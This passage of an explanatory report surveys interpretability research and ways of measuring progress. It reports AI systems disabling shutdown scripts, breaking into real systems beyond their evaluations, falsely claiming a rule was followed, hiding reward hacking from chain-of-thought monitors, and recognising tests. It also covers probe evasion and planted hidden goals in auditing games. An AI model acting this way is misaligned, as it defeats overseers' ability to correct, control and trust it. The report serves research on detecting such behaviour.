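| Steering vector (the difference) | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| During an evaluation | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| After subtracting the vector | 2 | 2 | 2 |

When the researchers subtracted the vector, the model misbehaved in about 8 per cent of cases. They had not explained how it recognises tests, and used only a difference between two prompts. Autoencoders did no better, despite years of work on them.

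Neither figure is the model's true rate of misbehaviour. The vector only partly suppressed the recognition, so 8 per cent could be too low. It could also be too high if the vector contains something related to bad behaviour and so caused some of the misbehaviour itself. Nanda and his colleagues don't think that happened, but they say researchers need to check for it. The experiment does show that nobody should have relied on the 0 per cent figure.

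It is less clear that the experiment supports all of Google DeepMind's advice. Lindsey's group of five tends to start with an interesting question and try things until they understand what is going on. Lindsey told the Google DeepMind team that he finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end, but not much help along the way. Nanda and his colleagues list the Sonnet 4.5 work among the successes of this looser style, but think most researchers would need more discipline to succeed with it.

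### An apparent refusal to shut down

Google DeepMind's own example began with behaviour that looked alarming. Researchers gave models access to a computer terminal and a series of maths problems to solve. The models learned that if they asked for the next problem, the computer would shut them down before they had finished the series. Some found and disabled the shutdown script. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes did so even when instructed to allow the shutdown.

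The team read Gemini's chain of thought and found a more mundane explanation than self-preservation, namely conflicting instructions. Gemini had been instructed to finish the maths problems and also to let itself be shut down. It couldn't do both, and it sometimes gave priority to the maths. To test this explanation, the team added to the prompt that shutdown took absolute precedence over everything else. Gemini then complied every time.

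A companion essay by Google DeepMind calls this kind of work the science of misalignment. If a model does something harmful, people need to know whether it was pursuing a bad goal or was confused, because the two call for different responses. In this case, the team settled the question without looking inside the network.

The finding doesn't cover every model. Palisade Research, a non-profit, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex programming models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer prompt. The Google DeepMind team could not examine those models and could only guess that the models treated the script as a coding puzzle. The method also depends on a model writing down the reasons it acts on, and would have been much less useful if Gemini had reasoned silently.

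### Anthropic's shorter horizon

On 3 December 2026, Lindsey gave silent reasoning as one of the main reasons for changing the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team. Over the previous year the team had moved towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Anthropic had found that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI had reported that the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If models do more of their thinking internally, people who read only what models write will miss more of it.

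The team also had incidents to investigate. On 30 July Anthropic reported three cases in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The models were running without their usual safeguards, and an outside evaluator's faulty set-up had let them reach the internet. Five days later the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5, which it had deliberately connected to the internet for a test, had taken unauthorised actions there. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security as well as the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. Interpretability researchers are a natural choice to work out what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

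The team still does basic science, studying how models think and how they generalise from their training, but no longer only by breaking them into small parts. One example is the Jacobian lens, a tool for reading which concepts a model represents partway through its layers. It estimates how a small change in a layer's activations would affect the model's output, and averages this over many pieces of text. Some pieces give such noisy estimates that they distort the average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that sorts the activations into clusters and mostly discards the clusters that give poor readings. It is better at revealing the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. Shone and Dunlap's work on single neurons also came from Anthropic, only a month before the announcement.

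### Translating activations into text

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) introduced Anthropic's natural language autoencoder, a tool for reading reasoning that a language model doesn't write out. It describes the model's activations in ordinary sentences instead of as a list of features.

It consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives the activations for a single token and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activations. The researchers first train both on summaries of text, so that the descriptions start out readable. They then train them together, rewarding the verbaliser when the reconstructor gets close to the original. They measure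 success as

share recovered = 1 − error of the rebuilt activations ÷ error from always guessing the average

If guessing the average gives an error of 1 and the reconstructor's error is 0.3, the description preserves 70 per cent of the variation. The finished autoencoders recover 60 to 80 per cent.

The descriptions could score well without being true or even readable. The two models could develop a private code, using strange word choices to carry information that people can't see. To check for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructor did only slightly worse, so it was probably relying on the ordinary meaning of the descriptions.

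Anthropic used the tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. An early version sometimes answered English questions in another language. In one case it replied in Russian to a message that mentioned vodka, but the descriptions referred to Russian well before that word appeared. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a question translated into English with an answer left in its original language, and they found such examples in the training data. The descriptions led them to search there, though they might have guessed the cause without the tool.

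The tool also revealed a trick by Claude Mythos Preview. During training, the model had to complete a programming task without using macros. It used one anyway and added a line to its program saying it hadn't. Its written reasoning didn't mention this, but the tool's descriptions suggested it was trying to mislead whoever graded the task.

The researchers then returned to the problem that had spoiled the tests of Sonnet 4.5. They took descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations at 50 random points in each transcript, and flagged the transcript if any description indicated that the model thought it was being tested. They flagged more than 5 per cent of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never wrote that it suspected a test. They flagged only two of 50 ordinary programming sessions, and in both the user was designing evaluations. The share of flagged transcripts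 fell when the researchers made the tests more realistic. It also rose when they steered the model towards the idea of a test, and fell when they steered it away.

These shares are useful for comparing tests but don't show how strongly a model suspects it is being tested. In a test of whether the model would use blackmail, the tool detected suspicion less often than the model openly expressed it, probably because the 50 random points missed the relevant sentences.

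Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also gave the tool to an AI agent that had to find out why another model misbehaved. With the tool, the agent could find the cause without seeing the model's training data, while sparse autoencoders did not reliably help it. But when the agent could search the part of the training data where the researchers had planted the cause, a plain text search worked well and the tool added nothing. This fits Google DeepMind's advice to try the simple method first.

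### Explanations that may be invented

The descriptions often contain false statements. One description of a passage about Korean history named a historical source that the passage didn't mention. Claims about the general subject are right more often than claims about details, and a claim is more likely to be true if it appears at several neighbouring tokens. Further training did not noticeably reduce the rate of false claims.

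Researchers can catch an invented source by reading the passage, but they can't check a claim that the model is planning to deceive someone this way. The verbaliser is a capable language model, so it might report a plausible guess about what the model is thinking instead of what the activations contain.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore test important claims in other ways. Before Opus 4.6 rhymed "grab it" with "rabbit", the descriptions of its activations at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" and related words in a description to fit a mouse instead, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations, and steered the model with the difference. About half the time, the model then ended the poem with a mouse or a house. This shows that the descriptions can capture something the model uses, although the changed poems were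 sometimes garbled.

The tool also requires a lot of computation. Training one for Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model took 16 high-end chips a day and a half, after the initial training on summaries. Describing every token becomes impractical in transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens, which are common in real audits. A description also gives the content of an activation without showing how the model computed it. Even so, Lindsey's team has found translating activations into text more tractable than fully explaining a network, and Anthropic now bases some of the monitors it runs on such tools. The team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

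### Discoveries that nobody could plan

Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, objected to the reasoning behind Google DeepMind's change. He thinks important science often comes from open-ended curiosity, and that asking how each project will help steers people away from it. He gives the example of Newton, who could not have predicted how mechanics would change the world, especially before he had invented it. If Newton had considered only plans likely to work within ten years, he might never have tried to invent it. Ngo considers pragmatic interpretability more principled than much other safety research, but fears that a generation of researchers has stopped trying to understand intelligence.

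Nanda and his colleagues accept that undirected research may produce the largest breakthroughs. They want part of the field to continue with it, but disagree about how much of it to do. They suspect that too many interpretability researchers already choose it because they enjoy it, so an additional researcher would probably do more good on a practical problem. They admit that they can't easily tell how crowded the ambitious programme is.

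Another commenter replied to Ngo that nearly all progress comes from small improvements, and that such improvements could greatly reduce the risk from AI without anyone solving alignment. A different commenter pointed out that curiosity about intelligence had helped create the danger.

Newton and Darwin are a biased sample because curious people who found nothing are mostly forgotten. Still, they show that requiring every project to state its use in advance would sometimes exclude the best ones. Google DeepMind's rule is looser because it lets researchers find the task after making the discovery. A two-week limit could still do harm if an idea needs a year of work before researchers can use it to make predictions.

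### Whether task scores crowd out understanding

Ngo sees a precedent in the history of AI. In his account, early researchers were trying to understand thinking, but with the rise of deep learning the field put that aim on hold in favour of scores that were easier to measure. He concedes that it is easy to fit such a story to events afterwards. Interpretability researchers might also put understanding on hold if they get credit only for better detectors.

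Google DeepMind answers that a task can test understanding directly. For example, if a model's refusals depend on a single direction in its activations (one particular pattern across them), then removing that pattern should make the model answer requests it would normally refuse. Experiments have confirmed this. By the same standard, Gao and colleagues passed a test of understanding when they used the bracket circuit to predict a model's mistakes.

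Researchers in the ambitious programme also used scores, judging autoencoders by how accurately they rebuilt activations. A task connected to a real use is probably a better guide, but it can also mislead. Nanda and his colleagues give the example of a lie detector that works only when a model explicitly thinks "I should lie now". It could get a perfect score on a benchmark of such cases and miss every carefully planned deception. They recommend regularly asking how a task might differ from the goal, and replacing the task when it does. That is sensible advice, but it relies on the judgement of researchers who may have spent months improving their score.

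### Models that learn to evade detectors

A detector may also stop working because the model changes. In September 2026 Goodfire was working on probes for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how its work is scored instead of doing the task. A commenter on Gao's essay warned that a model may learn to hide the cheating if developers penalise it in training whenever such a probe goes off.

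Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI saw this happen in 2025, with a monitor that read a model's chain of thought. When they penalised the model for writing down plans to cheat, it learned to leave out the plans and went on cheating. Activations may be harder to disguise than text, because the model needs them to do the work, but they can still be disguised. Luke Bailey and colleagues showed in 2024 that attackers can design inputs that draw harmful answers from a model while its activations look harmless to a probe.

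The usual reply is that developers should use detectors only to monitor a model, never to train it. This removes most of the pressure. But if a developer discards every version of a model that sets off the detector and releases the first one that doesn't, the released version may be one that the detector can't read. Keeping a second detector out of all such decisions would help, provided it doesn't share the first one's blind spots.

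Tools that turn activations into text, called verbalisers, may also miss information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that a model might contain information it can't put into words. For example, if someone has secretly trained a model to misbehave whenever it sees a certain phrase, a verbaliser may be unable to name the phrase, even though a mechanistic method could find it.

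## Measuring whether understanding of AI systems is improving

Nobody can measure understanding directly, so interpretability researchers use proxies, which differ between groups. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, researchers judge an autoencoder by how accurately it rebuilds activations, a circuit by how much of a behaviour it reproduces, and a steering vector by how far it changes a model's answers. A group can therefore improve its own score for years without anyone knowing whether its method explains more than other groups' methods.

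### Loss recovered

A common score for autoencoders is the loss recovered. A language model's loss is its average error in predicting the next token, so lower is better. Researchers measure this loss three times: with the model unchanged, with the autoencoder's rebuilt activations in place of the real ones, and with the real ones ablated (removed), often by setting them all to zero.

loss recovered = (ablated loss − loss with the explanation) ÷ (ablated loss − original loss)

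If the losses are 2.0 for the original model, 2.5 with the autoencoder and 12.0 after ablation, the score is (12.0 − 2.5) ÷ (12.0 − 2.0) = 95 per cent. This shows the rebuilt activations keep most of the information the model needs to predict ordinary text.

But a high score is easy to get, because the comparison is with a model with a whole layer wiped out, which can hardly predict anything. The remaining gap of 0.5, between a loss of 2.0 and 2.5, may still be a large drop in ability. If every tenfold increase in training compute cuts the loss by 11 per cent, roughly the rate OpenAI measured for language models in 2020, going from 2.5 to 2.0 would take about 82 times as much compute. When OpenAI put an autoencoder with 16 million features into GPT-4, the model's predictions fell to about the level of a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

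The score also depends on the method of ablation. Replacing activations with their average usually does less damage than setting them to zero. If the ablated loss were 4.0 instead of 12.0, the same autoencoder would score only 75 per cent. Converting the damage into lost compute would avoid this problem, but researchers often lack a good enough estimate of how loss falls with compute.

Even a score of 100 per cent would not show that the explanation is right. A completely different model with a loss of 2.5 would also get 95 per cent. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes an explanation that gives the same outputs as the model from one whose intermediate steps also match. For example, someone who thought Marr's binary cash register added in decimal would predict every total correctly but be wrong about the steps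 that produced it.

### Circuit faithfulness

Tests of circuits come closer to checking the steps, because researchers change parts of the model and see what happens. Two common scores are

necessity = 1 − performance without the circuit ÷ normal performance

sufficiency = performance with only the circuit ÷ normal performance

Suppose a model normally answers 90 per cent of questions correctly, but 54 per cent with the circuit disabled and 81 per cent with everything else disabled. The circuit's necessity is 1 − 54/90 = 0.4 and its sufficiency is 81/90 = 0.9. The low necessity might mean that the circuit is unimportant, or that backup parts took over, as they did in the circuit for choosing a name. The high sufficiency may also be less impressive than it looks, because if every question has two possible answers, guessing alone would get 50 per cent right and give a sufficiency of 0.56. The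 survey therefore recommends comparing each circuit with same-sized random sets of parts.

Both scores test which parts matter, but not whether researchers have correctly described what those parts do. Causal scrubbing also tests the description. For example, one neuron in the quotation-mark circuit is supposed to represent only whether a string opened with a single or a double quote. If so, researchers should be able to replace its activation on a string that opened with a double quote with its activation on another such string from an unrelated program, and the model should still close the original string correctly. If the model does worse, the neuron was carrying other information that the model needed. In a full test, researchers make every replacement that the hypothesis allows, throughout the network.

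A vague hypothesis can pass this test too easily. If it treats no two inputs as equivalent, it allows no replacements and passes automatically. Careful researchers can also settle on the wrong mechanism. In 2023 one team explained how small networks learn group operations, such as working out the combined effect of two shuffles. A second team argued in 2024 that this explanation was incomplete and proposed another, and in 2025 a third team showed that both were incomplete.

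Even a faithful circuit may cover only a small part of a model. The survey therefore recommends stating negative results narrowly, for example that there was no deception circuit among the parts with the top 10 per cent of scores.

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao also proposes a strict test for descriptions of features. Researchers would use the description alone to simulate when a feature is active, put the simulated activations into the model, and check whether it still performs as well. But if every method fails a test, as happens with the strictest ones Gao knows of, researchers can't use it to tell which method is better, so they use weaker tests and try to make them gradually stricter. Gao thinks this work is poorly rewarded, because a paper that finds a familiar kind of circuit under a stricter test looks no more impressive than the previous one, and wants the field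 to give more credit for rigour.

### Auditing games

Researchers can also test methods on a model with a hidden property that someone already knows, much as Jonas and Kording tested neuroscience methods on a microprocessor. In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a hidden goal, and other teams try to find it.

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to do whatever it believed automatic graders would reward, even when this made its answers worse, and to conceal that goal. Three of the four teams that investigated the model found the goal. Those three could study the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only talk to the model. People can therefore uncover a concealed goal, but it is unclear how much interpretability helped, because the successful teams could also search the data used to instill the goal.

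Human teams are expensive, and they can't play again once they know the answer. Later in 2025, Anthropic researchers replaced the people with AI agents so that they could repeat the game. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) then built a much larger set of targets. They chose 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. They planted each behaviour using either example conversations or documents describing it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a milder or a stricter method, for a total of 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

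The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the target, and in most versions it had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses and won if any was right. It played 16 times against each model with each tool.

| Extra tool | Share of games won |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Another AI writes many openings for the target to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
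| Another AI prompts the target to write the user's side of conversations | 53.2% |
| Another AI writes the first words of the target's answers | 51.6% |
| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |

The first three tools need no access to the model's activations. Tools that do use activations helped mainly with the easiest targets, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. Sparse autoencoders added little overall but sometimes helped. One model was secretly sceptical of AI regulation, and the agent found this in one game out of 16 without extra tools, in eight with an autoencoder, and in 15 when another AI wrote the first words of its answers.

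A tool may score low because the investigating agent used it badly. One target cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. An autoencoder picked out a feature for the format of such problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about code and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. AuditBench's ranking of tools could change as agents get better at using the same evidence.

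Results also depend heavily on how the target model was trained. Across all the tools, the agent won 51.3 per cent of games against models trained on documents and mildly trained not to confess, but only 22.2 per cent against those trained on conversations and more strictly trained not to confess. Against this second group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which group is more like a future model with a goal it developed by itself. Training a model on one narrow behaviour can leave obvious traces in its activations, so both groups may be too easy a test.

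Another weakness of the scoring is that every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, and an agent loses nothing for nine wrong guesses. A good score therefore shows that a tool helps find planted behaviours, but not that a developer could trust the tool's warnings about an ordinary model.

### Tiny networks that remain unexplained

Auditing games test whether someone can find one fact about a large model, while ARC's *AlgZoo* tests whether anyone can fully explain a tiny one. The family ARC has studied most consists of networks that learned to find the position of the second-largest number in a list.

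For ARC, explaining such a network means estimating its accuracy by reasoning from its weights, without just running it on examples. The smallest network in this family has ten parameters and takes two numbers as input, so it only has to find the smaller one. In the cases that matter most, it compares them using weights of opposite sign whose sizes match to within about one part in 2,000. It should therefore make mistakes only when the two numbers are almost equal. ARC used this to calculate an error rate of about one in 13,000, very close to the measured rate.

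ARC's stricter test, surprise accounting, also asks how much an explanation takes for granted. A check that could equally well have gone either way costs one bit of surprise. For the ten-parameter network, ARC made 18 such checks and found two pairs of numbers that matched to within one part in 2¹¹, which cost 11 bits each:

18 + 2 × 11 = 40 bits

ARC calls an explanation full if its total surprise is no more than the amount of selection that training needed to find the network. ARC thinks 40 bits is plausibly low enough. A long list of special cases would fail this test for a deeper network, because the list would contain more surprise than the weights. ENCODE's catalogue of active DNA would probably fail a similar test.

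ARC believes it more or less understands a network with 32 parameters, but it failed with the next one it studied closely, which has 432 parameters and is right 95.3 per cent of the time. For this network ARC set an easier challenge, which is to match the accuracy of random sampling with the same amount of computing. The typical error from sampling is

√(0.953 × 0.047 ÷ number of lists)

With 10,000 random lists, that is about 0.2 percentage points. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough if someone could do as well by reasoning from the weights.

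ARC worked out part of the network. One neuron keeps track of the largest number so far, and others do the same but leave out a recent number. Using this idea, ARC built a network by hand that was right 99 per cent of the time. But ARC couldn't match most of the trained network's neurons to those in its own version, so it hadn't found out how the trained network does the task.

A reader commenting on *AlgZoo* got further, describing how the network's activations follow a spiral that records position, with a small shift that shows whether the largest number came before or after the second-largest. Someone replied, asking the reader to turn this into an estimate of the network's accuracy. The reader gave a more detailed analysis but wasn't sure it was what the challenge required. If no one had asked for a number, the description might easily have passed for a full explanation.

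These results are discouraging for anyone who hopes to explain a commercial model completely. They matter less for partial explanations, since Gao and colleagues could predict the mistakes a model makes with brackets without explaining the rest of the model. Success on AlgZoo would not necessarily mean that people understand the models, because ARC wants an algorithm that produces the estimates and says its approach may not count as "interpretability".

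### Predicting what a model will do

Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals. This suggests a simple test, which the survey of interpretability calls explanation utility:

explanation utility = share predicted correctly with the explanation − share predicted correctly without it

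If people correctly predict 80 per cent of a model's answers with an explanation and 75 per cent without it, the explanation improves their accuracy by five percentage points. The comparison matters because anyone who has used a chatbot can already predict many of its answers. Such studies are expensive, and an explanation that helps an interpretability researcher may not help a doctor who uses the model.

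Researchers can also try to predict what will happen when they change a model. In May 2026, Goel, Kauvar and Turner of Anthropic tested this with features that look alike. When a model answers a question about the colour of grass, several features for "green" are active. They respond to similar text and promote similar words, but suppressing one changes the answer to "red", while suppressing another has no effect. The second feature connects to later features for the numerical colour codes that programmers use.

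The researchers collected ten groups of three to five similar features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer to a particular prompt when they suppressed it. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features from most to least likely to be that one, and scored the position of the right feature:

score = (position − 1) ÷ (number of features − 1)

A score of 0 is perfect, and guessing would average 0.5. If the right feature comes second out of five, the score is 1/4 = 0.25.

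| What Opus knew about each feature | Average score |
|---|---|
| Text that activates it most | 0.457 |
| That text and the words it promotes | 0.446 |
| That text and the later features it connects to | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Opus did little better than guessing when given the text and words that researchers usually use to describe a feature. The connections helped, but Opus was often wrong even with all the information. The test was small, and the researchers had chosen features that were hard to tell apart, so ordinary features may be easier. Still, the result is a reason to be wary of a feature's label. An auditor might see a feature for "desperation" and conclude that the model is desperate, when the feature only represents text about desperation. The researchers found several desperation features in Claude Haiku 4.5. Only one had connections that suggested acting on desperation,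 and only that one made the model attempt blackmail in a test when they amplified it.

A theory can predict well and still be wrong, as Ptolemy's astronomy was. A false theory is less likely to correctly predict what happens when researchers change a model, especially if the change creates conditions unlike those in which they developed the theory. But successful predictions are evidence only about the changes the researchers tested. For example, a steering vector that works on one set of prompts often works less well on a related set.

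### Safety benchmarks and general capability

Developers also measure safety without looking inside a model, using benchmarks of its behaviour. Scores on these benchmarks can rise because a model has become safer or just because it has become more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined how often capability could account for the scores.

They first took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, and combined them into one capability score for each model. They gave each test a weight that made the combined score capture as much of the variation between models as possible, about 71 per cent. They then checked whether a safety benchmark ranked the models in the same order, using

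rank correlation = 1 − 6 × sum of squared differences in rank ÷ (n³ − n)

where n is the number of models. If four models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 4 on safety, the squared differences add up to 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

Many safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability. The correlation was 0.79 for MT-Bench, in which a language model grades answers to 80 multi-part questions, and 0.62 for Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. By comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. A company could therefore improve its "alignment" score by training a larger model and present this as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

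These two examples are not very surprising, because both benchmarks measure which answers people prefer, and people prefer competent answers. When a benchmark correlates highly with capability, a rising score is poor evidence that safety research caused the improvement. To test that, researchers would have to compare models of similar capability, with and without the safety method. The benchmark may still be useful, since more capable models may really cause fewer accidents, even if they could do more harm in the wrong hands. Ren and colleagues add that a low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is good, because a benchmark that measured nothing would also have one.

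A different problem, found in more recent studies, is that safety benchmarks often disagree. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks described as tests of the same capability consistently ranked models in similar orders, but those described as tests of the same aspect of safety did not. For refusals, bias and the detection of unsafe content, the correlations were often close to zero or negative. The benchmarks may still be well made. A model may refuse to help build a weapon but readily help with fraud, so two good tests of refusal could rank it differently.

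Comparisons between a few models can also mislead. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) looked at two benchmarks for AI agents. One tests whether they refuse harmful tasks, and the other tests how well they judge whether an agent's actions were risky. Among seven models, those that did better on one benchmark seemed to do worse on the other, with a correlation of −0.64, but among 18 models there was almost no correlation (0.02). The study did not find good evidence of a single underlying quality that could be called safety.

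Some evidence suggests that safety can improve separately from capability. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, reports that training aimed specifically at safety made agents substantially less vulnerable than general gains in capability would predict. But a developer who averages several safety benchmarks into one score can raise that score by improving on the easiest benchmark, or by training a model that detects when it is being tested.

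## Dividing effort between understanding and tasks

Even with a perfect measure of understanding, a funder deciding how much to spend on understanding-first research would need to know what each kind of research usually returns and how long the return takes. Officials and economists have tried to measure both from the histories of weapons, inventions and medical grants.

### Two studies with opposite answers

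In the 1960s the US Department of Defense wanted to find out which of its research had been useful. Its scientists and engineers examined 20 weapon systems and other pieces of equipment, such as missiles, naval mines and a transport aircraft. They compared each one with the equipment it replaced, picked out the new technology, and traced it back to "events" in which people first had an idea and tested it. They found 710 events, according to the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering's *Project HINDSIGHT* (1969).

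Only 9 per cent of the events were scientific research, and the rest were work on technology. Chalmers Sherwin and Raymond Isenson, who led the project, reported in 1967 that 0.3 per cent, or about two of the 710 events, came from undirected science, which scientists do without a particular need in mind.

The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much undirected science, commissioned its own study, TRACES. Researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology traced the origins of five civilian innovations, including the contraceptive pill, the video tape recorder and the electron microscope. They classed about 70 per cent of the events in these histories as "non-mission" research, which scientists had done for the sake of knowledge.

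Much of the disagreement comes from how far back the two studies looked. The Hindsight teams went back only to the end of the Second World War, about 20 years. The TRACES researchers went back as far as the 1850s. Their history of ferrites, the magnetic materials in early computer memories, begins with crystal chemistry in 1895 and ends in the 1950s. The table shows how many of the TRACES events had happened by various points before an innovation appeared.

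| Years before the innovation | Non-mission events | Mission-oriented events |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30% | 22% |
| 20 | 70% | 38% |
| 10 | 85% | 62% |

If TRACES had covered just 20 years, it would have missed 70 per cent of the non-mission events but only 38 per cent of the mission-oriented ones.

Sherwin and Isenson did not dispute the value of undirected science over 50 years or more. They thought such science reached engineers mainly through general theories, handbooks and university courses. An engineer who used Newton's laws to design a missile was relying on undirected science, but the Hindsight teams had no way to count that use.

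The choice of cases also affected the results. Hindsight covered improvements to existing equipment, where engineers often know what they need, while TRACES covered new inventions. The TRACES teams also classified their own events without detailed rules. Each agency got the answer that favoured its own way of funding research. Lane (2023), in *Project Hindsight Versus Traces*, accuses the NSF of using "very unscientific" studies to discredit Hindsight. The lack of detailed rules gives this accusation some support, but Hindsight would still have left out the older science if TRACES had used stricter rules.

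For alignment, the delays Hindsight measured may be more useful than either study's percentages. Basic research on a specific problem took about nine years to reach a weapon, and some undirected research took 20 or more. Even research that starts from a specific need may therefore be too slow if the deadline is close. But the most widely used scientific work, such as the research behind transistors and information theory, mostly did not belong to any one weapon project. The people guiding it knew engineers' problems in detail, so it was close to Pasteur's kind of research.

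### Following grants forwards

Both studies started with successful technologies and worked backwards. They left out research that led nowhere, so they can't show how much a dollar spent on either kind of research returns.

Li, Azoulay and Sampat (2017) avoided this problem by starting with the grants. They took 365,380 grants that the NIH awarded between 1980 and 2007, nearly all of its grants in that period, and looked for patents that followed. Only 8.4 per cent led directly to a patent, but 31 per cent produced research that a company's patent later cited. Under 1 per cent led directly to a patent on a drug that reached the market, and 5 per cent produced research that such a patent cited.

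They then used software to sort the grants by the subjects in their summaries. Companies' patents cited research from 35 per cent of the grants that concerned a disease and 30 per cent of those that did not. Patents for approved drugs cited the two groups at about the same rate, although patents citing the second group tended to take longer. Li and colleagues therefore found little support for doubts about the value of basic research, or for the claim that it is much more productive than applied research.

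These measures are imperfect. Inventors may cite an article for legal reasons without having used it, and a grant can also be useful by training a scientist who later works for a company. Nor is a grant about a disease necessarily task-first, since a study of how huntingtin kills neurons would count as disease research even if its immediate goal was to explain the process. The comparison is therefore more between research subjects than between strategies.

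A companion study by Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues is better evidence that the money itself made a difference. They used quirks in the NIH's rules that gave some research areas more money than others, and estimated that an extra $10 million led to 2.3 more patents by companies.

### Longer grants and riskier research

In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two of them but thought the third, a way to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells, was almost certain to fail. Capecchi got the grant and spent nearly all his effort on the third project anyway. It worked, and when he applied for a renewal in 1984 the reviewers wrote that they were glad he had ignored them. In 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for the work.

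Capecchi could easily have lost his funding. In *Incentives and Creativity* (2009), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso tested whether scientists take more risks when failure threatens their funding less. They studied biologists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private American funder. HHMI chose people rather than projects, appointed them for five years and usually renewed them at least once. Its first review was lenient, and anyone it dropped got two more years of money while looking for another funder. A typical NIH grant lasted three to five years and paid for a specific project.

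The comparison group was NIH-funded scientists in the same fields who had won prestigious early-career prizes. Compared with them, HHMI's scientists published 39 per cent more papers overall and 96 per cent more papers in the most cited 1 per cent. They also had 35 per cent more flops, meaning papers with fewer citations than their least cited paper from before the appointment. The extra flops suggest that HHMI had not simply picked better scientists, since better scientists taking the same risks would probably have had fewer.

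However, HHMI did not choose researchers at random, and it also gave them prestige and often more money. The blog Nintil calls the effect "perhaps too good to be true" and doubts that the approach would work as well beyond a small elite. The study also measured citations, which don't show whether anyone put the research to use. The study is still a reason for alignment funders to give some researchers several years of freedom. Google DeepMind's two-week limit on exploration is far shorter than even an NIH grant, although a researcher who reaches it only has to change projects, not find a new job.

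### Why some researchers should back the less likely approach

The philosopher Philip Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, argues that working on the approach that looks best can be rational for each scientist but bad for the field if everyone does it. He imagines chemists in 1787 choosing between Lavoisier's new chemistry and the older theory that burning things release a substance called phlogiston. The evidence slightly favours phlogiston until noon on 23 April, when one experiment makes it slightly favour Lavoisier's theory. If every chemist works on the better-supported theory, they all switch to Lavoisier's as soon as they hear the result, although the two theories are still almost equally likely.

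In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have proved that no force could move the continents. A few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept working on continental drift anyway, and the theory turned out to be right. Kitcher thinks their stubbornness was good for the field even if the evidence was against them at the time. He says the same of Joseph Priestley, even though the phlogiston theory Priestley kept defending was wrong.

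Kitcher also gives a mathematical version, in which chemists want to find the structure of an important molecule and can use either of two methods. If *n* people work on a method, then

chance of success = q × (1 − e^(−kn))

Here *q* is the method's chance of success with unlimited people, and *k* sets how quickly extra people help. The first few people add the most. If there are *N* people in total, and only one of the methods can work, the best number to put on the more promising method is

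n = (kN + ln q₁ − ln q₂) ÷ 2k

Suppose there are 100 chemists, *k* is 0.05, and *q* is 0.6 for the first method and 0.2 for the second. The best split is (5 + 1.1) ÷ 0.1 = 61 chemists on the first method and 39 on the second. The chance that someone finds the structure is then 74 per cent, compared with 60 per cent if all 100 use the better method. But with only 20 chemists, all should use the better method. A large field therefore has more reason to divide its effort than a small team.

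Kitcher asks whether scientists with "baser motives" than the search for truth might help produce the right division of effort. In this example they would. If all 100 chemists use the first method, each has about a 0.6 per cent chance of being the one who succeeds. A chemist who is the only one to switch to the second method has a chance of nearly 1 per cent, so wanting personal credit is a reason to switch.

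Kitcher also considers methods that make little progress until they have a critical mass of people. If one method could use the whole workforce productively, splitting the field would leave both methods short of people, so everyone should use the better one. Nobody knows whether ambitious interpretability needs a large team to make progress. If it does, keeping a few people on it as insurance may achieve very little.

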